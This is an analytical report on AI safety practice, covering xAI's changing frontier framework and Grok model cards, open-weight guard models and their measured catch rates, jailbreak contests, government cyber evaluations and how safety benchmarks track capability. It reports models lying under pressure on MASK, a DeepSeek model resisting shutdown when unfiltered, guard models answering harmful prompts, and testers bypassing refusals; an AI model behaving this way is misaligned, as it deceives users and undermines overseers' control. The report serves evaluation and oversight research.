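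- Grok must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it is under pressure to lie.

xAI's limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark, and Grok 4 passed with 43%. xAI had proposed the 50% figure in February, which is evidence that it did not choose the limit to fit the result, but a limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time offers little protection. xAI had no other numerical limit for loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published two weeks after the framework, made the more basic objection that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

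The limit on biology and chemistry questions was much more relevant, but the Grok 4 card gives no result for it. xAI reported instead that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand requests for help with a wide range of crimes, and at most 1% when the testers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Those figures are good, but a reader can't determine from them whether the model met the framework's limit.

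xAI had also softened some of the wording since February. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the final version, it "may" do either. xAI also removed the sentence about adequate safeguards and said it would instead "balance various factors" when deciding on a release. Both versions allowed it to release a model that did badly on a safety test if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

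xAI copied other organizations' safety tests, which was easy to do. For the Grok 4 model card, it used Anthropic's test of flattery, OpenAI's test of persuasion and evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. It did not copy the practices that would have constrained it, such as giving a named person or body the power to stop a release.

### The weapons filters

With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions of the virology test, far above the experts' average. xAI responded by adding AI-powered filters to all its products. These screen for detailed help with particular steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies or growing a pathogen, and return a short refusal when they detect it. xAI added no comparable filter for cyberattacks, because outside testers had found Grok weaker than a human professional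 at carrying out a whole attack. If that finding was right, xAI focused on the greatest danger.

Outsiders could not tell how well xAI's filters worked. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of several developers, objected that xAI had not explained what its filters were or how good they were, and called its claims about refusals dubious. It credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence for their safeguards, but was nearly as critical of Google DeepMind as of xAI, so the secrecy was not limited to late adopters.

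xAI then began publishing safety documents routinely, with the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. Both describe filtering user inputs and training the model on examples of correct refusals. xAI had given the system prompt much of the credit for Grok 4's refusals. Training is a sturdier basis for refusals than a system prompt, which someone can quickly change.

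### Sexual images of real people

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) found that Grok had enabled people to create and spread nonconsensual sexual deepfakes on a large scale, including some of children and teenagers. The organisation, which rates technology for families, also found that Grok's "Kids Mode" still produced sexually violent language. In the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and its reviewers cited reports of "mass generation" of child sexual abuse material.

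xAI had issued a new version of its framework only weeks before the assessment. It wrote xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, to comply with California's new law, and kept the two numerical limits. It also took over the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Sexual images fall outside that definition however many people they humiliate. One could stretch the framework's general policy of refusing clearly criminal requests to cover them, but none of its tests or limits does.

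The gap is partly deliberate, since frontier frameworks cover extreme risks and a company can handle other harms elsewhere. For example, xAI's model card for Grok 4 lists filters against child sexual abuse material, but either those filters did not cover the image tools or they did not work well enough. In July 2026, xAI reported that its newest model complied with none of the harmful requests in a child-safety test, but that model works mainly in text, so the result is weak evidence about image generation.

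### The 2026 rewrite and the newest models

The index's reviewers judged that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions" at xAI, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI had called its two limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which sounds like a condition for release, but the reviewers found nobody with defined authority to enforce it. The December version made the same "risk owners" responsible for reducing a risk and for auditing whether the company followed the framework. The reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index.

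The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so it could not consider the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. That version partly addresses the criticism. xAI now promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to make a full assessment at least once a year. It has added large-scale manipulation to its list of dangers, and it plans for theft by state-backed attackers as well as by other criminals. But xAI has removed the numerical limits and the names of the tests, and it refers to thresholds and risk tiers without stating them.

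| Version | Numerical limits | Rule for releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only | Safeguards adequate only if results are within thresholds, with an exception for large benefits |
| August 2025 | Two | xAI balances "various factors" |
| December 2025 | The same two | The same, with a review of test results before release |
| June 2026 | None stated | xAI proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |

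The release rule thus became stricter just as outsiders lost the ability to check it. For example, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, calls the model's dangerous biological knowledge "sub-threshold" but gives no threshold. It also reports that Grok 4.5 refused 96.7% to 97.9% of dangerous requests about weapons. The model therefore answered about 2% to 3% of them, which would have met the old limit of 1 in 20 if the two tests were comparable. So xAI probably did not drop the limit to release this model.

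The honesty figures are harder to interpret. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate was 0.67%, compared with 43% for Grok 4, but xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The company now treats the result as an indicator rather than a test a model can fail.

xAI addressed one of the reviewers' criticisms in form only. They had complained that it published no data on whether Grok could automate AI research, an ability Anthropic tracks as a possible source of catastrophe. The Grok 4.5 card includes a test of this, made up of 29 tasks from xAI's own engineering work. But xAI presents a high score as a selling point, and the card doesn't specify a level of ability that would require more protection.

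SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 later that summer, and LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* gives a rare outside view of how it refuses biological requests. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, whereas other companies' models relied mostly on separate filters. This let Grok distinguish between similar requests, so it would help to neutralise a virus but not to redesign one. The test therefore gives little evidence about Grok's filters, which matter most when a jailbreak gets past the model's own reasoning. SpaceXAI promotes LatchBio's scores in its announcement, so the test may not have been fully independent.

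The latest model is Grok 4.7, from September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of whether models block malicious requests, LatchBio's for biology and HackerBench for hacking. The article does not mention that HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test, described as internal in the company's Grok 4.5 card.

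Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, failed in a different way. In 2026 users discovered that it could upload the entire folder in which they ran it, and one person reported that it had uploaded their passwords, private keys and family photos. Musk promised to delete all the data, and the company disabled the feature and published the tool's code, but Willison had seen no official explanation of the cause. The June framework includes a general assurance that xAI protects users' content, but its four main categories of risk do not include the company's own software taking that content.

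### What improved, and whether the framework was the cause

Several things got better after xAI adopted a framework:

- Safety documents arrive sooner. The Grok 4 card took six weeks. Grok 4.5 was out by July 9, when Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the launch, and its card is dated five days later.
- The keyword filters of July 2025 gave way to AI-based filters for biological and chemical weapons, and by Grok 4.5 the company also had controls for hacking requests.
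- Outside evaluators received an early version of a model to probe for catastrophic risks, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). For Grok 4, the only outside testing that xAI described was of hacking ability.

The argument that some protection is better than none is strongest here, because the baseline risk was high. xAI admitted in the Grok 4 card that earlier versions had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". A filter that stops most amateurs from getting such help is worth having even if an expert could get around it.

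It is much less clear that the framework caused these changes. The first filters appeared a month before the final framework, just after an outsider publicised their absence. xAI itself attributes the better filters to Grok 4's strong knowledge of biology, which would have been a reason to improve them even without a framework. California's law and the European code then gave the company legal reasons to document more. The framework probably helped most with documentation, since it described publishing test results as one of its practices, but the dates fit the other explanations equally well.

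No one can calculate how much safer Grok became, because xAI changed its tests along the way and there are no results on the same test before and after. Grok also became more widely available. Grok 4.5 went to every user of the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX has since acquired, and into add-ins for Microsoft Office. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI promotes the model mainly on its abilities and efficiency, so there is little reason to credit the framework with this wider reach.

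xAI has a reasonable defence of its lighter approach. SpaceXAI argues that a model which refuses routine biological work makes it harder for doctors and researchers to detect outbreaks, and it rates this danger as highly as that of helping an attacker. The benefit is real, although treating the two as equal is difficult to justify for requests that could lead to a pandemic. xAI also argues that running Grok in public on X exposes faults quickly. The antisemitic posts bear this out, since people noticed them at once and the company had to respond within days. But the public found the fault by being exposed to it, and nobody would see a private conversation about pathogens. xAI concedes in the framework that the privacy of most AI use limits what outsiders can report.

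### Whether anyone relied on the framework

The framework did harm through false assurance only if someone trusted Grok more because of it. The best evidence of that would be a procurement file or an official's stated reasons for not acting against xAI, and the company's frameworks and model cards cite neither. Buyers and officials mostly make such decisions out of public view, so someone may still have relied on the framework.

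California's regulators now depend on xAI's framework to a limited extent, because the state holds a company to its own published policy. They could have compared a test result with the December version's limit of 1 in 20. With the June version, they would have to argue about what xAI should have considered acceptable.

Willison's reaction in July 2025 suggests that safety documents can affect developers' trust. He wrote that xAI had to do far better if it expected people to build on Grok, and he criticized the lack of a model card. If other customers think the same way, xAI can win some of them back by publishing a card, and few of them will check whether the card reports the result that the framework requires.

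Military buyers may care less about a developer's reputation for caution. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI is committed to deploying its systems for military use "without ideological constraints". A company that advertises its lack of restrictions is not relying on such a reputation, and Grok's public failures would have made one hard to acquire. False assurance is therefore a weaker explanation for Grok's spread than it would be for the spread of a model whose developer people already regard as careful.

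## Free safety tools and the developers of open-weight models

xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it can add a filter within days of a public failure. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do this only for its own service. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it for others, a deployer, has to supply a filter of their own, and several AI companies give one away. It is usually a guard model, which is a separate model that screens the inputs or outputs of another model for harmful content. Meta offers Llama Guard, Google offers ShieldGemma, OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard.

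A free guard model is a very easy way to spread a safety practice. A less careful developer can use one without a safety team or a policy, and needs only the file and a computer to run it on. A deployer can just as easily adopt the practice in part, by running the model on its loosest setting, screening requests but not replies, or mentioning in the documentation that a filter exists and leaving the rest to customers.

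### How a guard model screens a conversation

Llama Guard 4 is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Its page on the download site Hugging Face, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, explains that a deployer can use it to screen requests, replies or both. With both checks switched on, a conversation goes through these steps:

1. A user sends a request, and the deployer's software passes it to the guard model before the main model receives it.
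2. The guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the request is unsafe, it also outputs a code for the type of harm. There are 14 types, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction.
3. The deployer's software acts on the verdict. It will usually block an unsafe request, but the deployer could also have it record the request or send it to a person.
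4. If the request passes, the main model writes a reply.
5. The software gives the guard model the request and the reply together. As *Llama Guard*, a guide in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, explains, the guard model then classifies the reply in the context of the request. This matters for a reply like "yes, that should work".
6. If the reply passes, the user sees it. Otherwise the user sees a refusal.

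Screening requests stops harmful ones before the main model answers, but it also blocks requests that the model would have handled well, such as a question about suicide from someone who needs help. Screening replies instead gives the main model a chance to answer safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, screening requests prevented more harmful output than screening replies did, but also caused more refusals.

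Alibaba's Qwen team says its guard model, Qwen3Guard, covers 119 languages and dialects. It has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context. The software described in Mozilla.ai's guide *Qwen3 Guard* lets a deployer choose whether to allow controversial messages, and it blocks any message for which it can't read a verdict. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes the rules and the guard model reasons about whether a message breaks them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. This suits companies with specialists who can write good rules, but less careful developers are the least likely to employ such specialists.

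### What a filter catches and what gets through

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful replies in English and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. Suppose a deployer's model writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 69 of these and lets 31 through. It also blocks 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only about 6% of the 1,158 replies it blocks are harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 replies were harmful, that share would be 0.6%.

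The filter cuts failures by 69%, so by the formula in the opening section, use would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit. But the deployer will hear from many of the 1,089 users whose harmless replies the filter blocked, and will probably never hear about the 69 harms it prevented. A deployer who cares little about safety therefore has an obvious reason to loosen the filter or turn it off.

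Llama Guard 4 did much worse in an outside test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts, a little over half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the unsafe prompts. The published results imply a false-alarm rate of 11%, the same as in Meta's test. The table applies the results for four well-known guard models to 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

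| Guard model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, blocking "controversial" | 84% | 46% | 16 | about 4,550 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, allowing "controversial" | 47% | 7% | 53 | about 680 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 55 | about 1,180 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 67 | about 1,090 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 7% | 75 | about 710 |

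Harsh and colleagues rank the models by catch rate, because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard comes first on its strict setting but would come tenth of the 14 on its loose one. The strict setting blocks almost half of harmless traffic, which few companies would accept, so many deployers would choose the loose setting. Even then, Qwen3Guard does better than the other three models on both catch rate and false alarms.

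The false-alarm rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because most of the harmless prompts were borderline. They all came from a collection that software had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues counted anything up to 0.5 as harmless, and about four in five of the harmless prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the unsafe prompts were also fairly mild, since profanity counted as unsafe. Harsh and colleagues left out prompts about weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, so we can learn little from their results about the gravest risks. Llama Guard 4 missed only about a fifth of explicit material such as violence, but 83% of subtler material.

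Meta's test used replies and Meta's own categories, so the difference between 69% and 33% does not show that Meta exaggerated. It is still a problem for a deployer who reads only Meta's page and expects 31 of every 100 harmful messages to get through, because 67 will if their traffic resembles the outside test. Similarly, in OpenAI's own tests, described in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, gpt-oss-safeguard applied several policies at once more accurately than the much larger gpt-5-thinking, but the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard came second to last in the outside test. Different rules may explain some of this difference, since gpt-oss-safeguard depends on the rules it receives.

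### How many deployers use guard models

In April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face listed about 93,000 downloads for the two gpt-oss-safeguard models together and 11.7 million for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose models they could protect. That is about one download of a guard model for every 125 downloads of the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 4 had 76,428 downloads in a month that spring.

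These numbers suggest that few deployers use the filters, but Alibaba's smallest guard model is an exception. PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B* lists 3.1 million downloads but only 73 likes, so a few automated systems that download the file repeatedly may account for much of the total. A model this small also takes little compute to run on every message, which gives real deployers a good reason to choose it.

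Download counts are unstable as well. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had 50,400 downloads in the April listing but 5,595 in a month by August. A few heavy downloaders probably stopped, since nine in ten users are unlikely to have given up on it within four months. Counts from one site also leave out downloads from other sources. The *gpt-oss-safeguard* page on Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, showed 132,000 downloads by April, more than the monthly figure on Hugging Face.

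Even if the download counts are accurate, the ratio of 1 to 125 is weak evidence about how many systems run without protection. A company can download a guard model once and use it to screen millions of conversations with several models, or try it for an afternoon and delete it. Many people who download gpt-oss never offer it to the public, and a researcher who runs it alone on a laptop may not need a filter. Other deployers use a commercial filter or write their own. Stronger evidence would come from asking deployers what they run, or from sending test requests to self-hosted systems and counting how many systems screen them.

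The uptake figures are relevant to Mistral's argument that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Customers can add them with free tools, but the argument is a good defence only if they do, and the developer usually has no way to check.

### Tests on unfamiliar material

Guard models tend to do worst on requests unlike those in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate business. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

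Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training, which would inflate their scores. That is plausible, but the new prompts were also subtler, which may explain part of the drop. There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. A 57-point drop is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models on the new prompts could be.

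Young also found that two guard models, including the Granite Guardian model that performed best on new prompts, sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. If a deployer's software doesn't check for this, the filter could produce the content it was supposed to stop.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested whether more varied training helps. Adding some of the paper's test collections to a guard model's training data sometimes helped it catch more in the others. Larger guard models consistently did better in this work, whereas Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between size and catch rate. The two results are compatible, because Harsh and colleagues compared products from different companies, which differ in much more than size.

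Guard models are still useful. Young cites a result in which screening live conversations with WildGuard, a free guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, reduced successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%. A deployer with an unprotected model has good reason to want an improvement that large. The risk is that the deployer assumes the rate will stay at 2.4% against next year's attacks.

### Shared tests and who maintains them

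Outside groups also give away tests, so a developer without a safety team can at least evaluate its model. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains a suite of hazard tests for chat models, and Meta based Llama Guard's categories on the consortium's list of hazards. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means a model presents as low or lower risk than other available models, "not that it is risk free". SecureBio maintains BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. The prompts cover topics that a model should keep from everyone, topics suitable for verified researchers, and harmless biology that a model should discuss freely. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) runs a community where safety workers try out open guard models and send feedback to their makers.

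Developers can adopt only part of a shared test, as with any other safety practice. HarmBench pairs 400 harmful requests with 16 kinds of attack that disguise them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* presents results from a popular leaderboard that gives models the same requests without the attacks. It marks this easier version as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. A developer can therefore report an excellent HarmBench score for a model that was never tested against the attacks.

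### Which protections travel with the weights

Whether a safeguard lasts depends mostly on where the developer puts it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes safeguards inside the model from safeguards around it. Anyone running their own copy can switch off the safeguards around the model. They can often remove the ones inside it too, but the effort required varies widely.

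| Protection | In a downloaded copy? | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Yes | Better than any defence added later, but no guarantee |
| Training the model to refuse | Yes | People who have the weights can often undo it quickly |
| A guard model released alongside | Only if the deployer installs it | The deployer can switch it off |
| Monitoring use and banning abusers | No | Works only on the developer's own service |
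| Repairs after release | No | Old copies keep their faults |

Filtering the training data works because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, with little loss of ability. But it is laborious, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. A filter will also miss some dangerous passages and discard some useful ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering, but UK AISI notes that the public does not know how they do it or how well it works.

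The protections that are easiest to share, such as guard models, are also the easiest for a developer to leave off. A careful company can give a guard model to a careless one in an afternoon, but it can't filter that company's training data, and filtering is no longer possible once the model has been trained.

UK AISI considers removable safeguards useful against accidents and unsophisticated abusers, and as components that other developers can build into products. An ordinary business that wants its customer-service assistant to behave doesn't want to disable its own filter, so a removable guard model serves it nearly as well as a permanent one. But a removable guard model does almost nothing to stop a determined attacker who has a private copy of the open-weight model.

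A developer can also take precautions before releasing a model. UK AISI recommends that outside auditors get full access to the model and test how dangerous it could become if someone modified it. The developer can release the weights in stages, first to a limited group, or keep the most dangerous models closed. These steps matter more for open-weight models because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

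### What the developers test and publish

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a demanding test of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The company trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. This tested what a capable abuser could make of the model, which is the relevant question when anyone can modify it.

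The other large open-weight developers had published much less by the middle of 2026, when the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral failing grades for risk assessment. DeepSeek has since promised to test models with its filters off before releasing the weights. This is better than testing only the filtered service, but it is a weaker test than OpenAI's if it covers only DeepSeek's original model and not the modified versions that others could make.

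Alibaba gives away the guard model with the highest catch rate in the outside test, but in July it had no published safety framework. A company can be good at building filters and still be bad at deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Safety tools also don't move only from companies with good reputations to companies with bad ones. For example, a deployer of OpenAI's open models might do better with Alibaba's filter than with OpenAI's.

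Chinese developers also answer to their own industry and government. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. Among other things, they promised to be more open about their models and to test them for weaknesses. As with the Seoul commitments, there was no penalty for breaking them.

The state's rules are much firmer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to keep prohibited content out of their services, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. A 2024 technical standard calls for services to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that they should not answer. Few careful Western companies have to meet such a numerical limit. But most of the standard concerns political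 content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy, with little on weapons or loss of control. The rules also apply only to public services in China, so a developer can comply by filtering its own website, and a foreign company that downloads the weights gets none of that filtering. Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and concluded that existing governance was not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

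### What government evaluators found

The British government tests open-weight models whether or not their developers do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open models of mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, some simple enough for a technically minded novice and others at expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

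UK AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks against whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model of about the same age. Overall, UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

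Safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past its refusals. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attack simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Price matters to the harm formula because an attacker who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5 will make more attempts.

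UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Moonshot was not among the nine companies in the July index, so government tests are a particularly useful source of outside evidence about its models.

The gap limits what careful companies can achieve alone. If Anthropic or OpenAI puts strong safeguards on a new hacking ability, they protect the world from it mainly until an open model catches up. UK AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare. A few months is enough to repair many software flaws, so the delay is valuable. UK AISI cautions that the comparison covers only hacking, and that open models may not soon repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update*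 (2025) estimated that open models in general lag closed ones by less than a year.

### When the refusal comes from a filter

A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model was trained to, or because a filter blocked the request before the model could answer. The user sees a refusal either way, but a downloaded model keeps only the refusals it was trained to give. SecureBio distinguished between the two when it tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with all their safeguards on refused every request in a test about evading safety screening, but an early version with the filters off rarely refused. OpenAI had not released that early version, and after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied one that refused every request without the filters.

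This was a success for outside testing, and customers were never at risk from that fault. But someone who tested only the finished product would have believed the model itself was well behaved. The same mistake would be much worse for an open-weight developer, because people download the version without filters.

The company Artificial Analysis took account of this when it launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company tests closed models through their makers' services, with any filters in place, and runs open-weight models itself without filters. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This method gives a fair estimate of what a motivated abuser could get from each model. It is less fair for comparing how well companies train their models, because filters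 help the closed ones. It also understates the safety of an open model whose deployer has installed a good filter.

When the cloud company Ubicloud counted only the models' own refusals, however, open models matched a leading closed model on standard published tests, including HarmBench. Ubicloud excluded any prompt that a provider had blocked before the model received it. The models may have matched partly because those tests have become too easy.

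Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests to break AI models, keeps its test questions private to avoid this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of the company's newest contest, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%), from Nvidia's open-weight family. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would break GPT-6.1 Terra 3% of the time and Nemotron 70% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts clearly turn a modest difference between models into a large one.

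One model can't represent all open-weight models, but other reports have similar findings. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open-weight models did worst when they acted as agents. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, wrote that open models appeared to have laxer guardrails than closed ones.

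Shared standards could narrow the difference if the companies that need them took part. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a common list of risks, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than 20 other organisations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral are not among them.

Hosted models can also change, for better or worse, after a buyer has checked them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most hosted models behaved consistently over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to 57%. A downloaded copy stays the same, so old test results still apply to it, but any faults also remain.

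A buyer therefore has to know whether a model was tested with the provider's filters. In Concordia AI's evaluation, a DeepSeek model resisted shutdown much more often without the filters than with them. A company that approves the model based only on the filtered result, then downloads the weights to keep its data private, is running the unfiltered version.

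## Safety benchmarks and training penalties that can mislead

A buyer who knows exactly which version of a model somebody tested still has to decide what the score means. A less careful developer can easily copy benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The developer can nearly as easily penalise a model during training for bad behaviour that it mentions in its written reasoning, since the trainers already have the text. Either practice can produce a number that improves while the system stays as dangerous as before.

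### Safety scores that track general ability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary ability tests did not. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single number could summarise much of the difference between them. To calculate it, they used a standard technique called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, and they used it as each model's capability score.

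They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They repeated the analysis with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, in place of capability for the 21 models for which they had estimates.

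| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78% | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62% | 62% |
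| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 29% | 3% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Prejudiced guesses when the facts are unclear | −37% | −18% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful choices in text-based games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% | −67% |

The correlations are highest for tests that a model can pass by knowing more. For example, researchers use GPQA in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a model can raise its score by learning science. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises that an act is wrong, but a model can recognise this and still do it. MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test what a model does, and more capable models did worse on both.

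The formula a benchmark uses can matter as much as its questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest version of the formula the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and across language models it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. Another measure of calibration error, which does not reward accuracy, correlated with it at only 20%.

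A developer that does no safety work can therefore report better results on TruthfulQA or ETHICS each time it trains a larger model. Careful companies also present capability scores as safety measures. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for doing this with the unambiguous half of the BBQ bias test. The test's makers included those questions only for comparison, and scores on them correlated with capability at 77%.

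The improvement still has value when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever the cause. But the same growth in ability can make a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm, which a test of common misconceptions doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues point out that a test can also have a low correlation with capability and still measure nothing useful.

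The 40% threshold is also less precise than it seems. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to above 60%. The large correlations are much too high to be explained by sampling error, but the exact figures apply to models from early 2024.

Later studies of other safety properties have found both improvement and decline. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) found that the most advanced models' written reasoning was more faithful to how they reached their answers, which suggests that faithfulness improves with capability. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening in newer models. Neither result directly retests the 2024 correlations,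 but both support the 2024 study's main advice to measure how a safety score relates to capability, because intuition is a poor guide.

Ren and colleagues also called for tests that separate honesty from accuracy. MASK, the honesty test in xAI's earlier frameworks, comes closer to this.

### Scores that overstate safety

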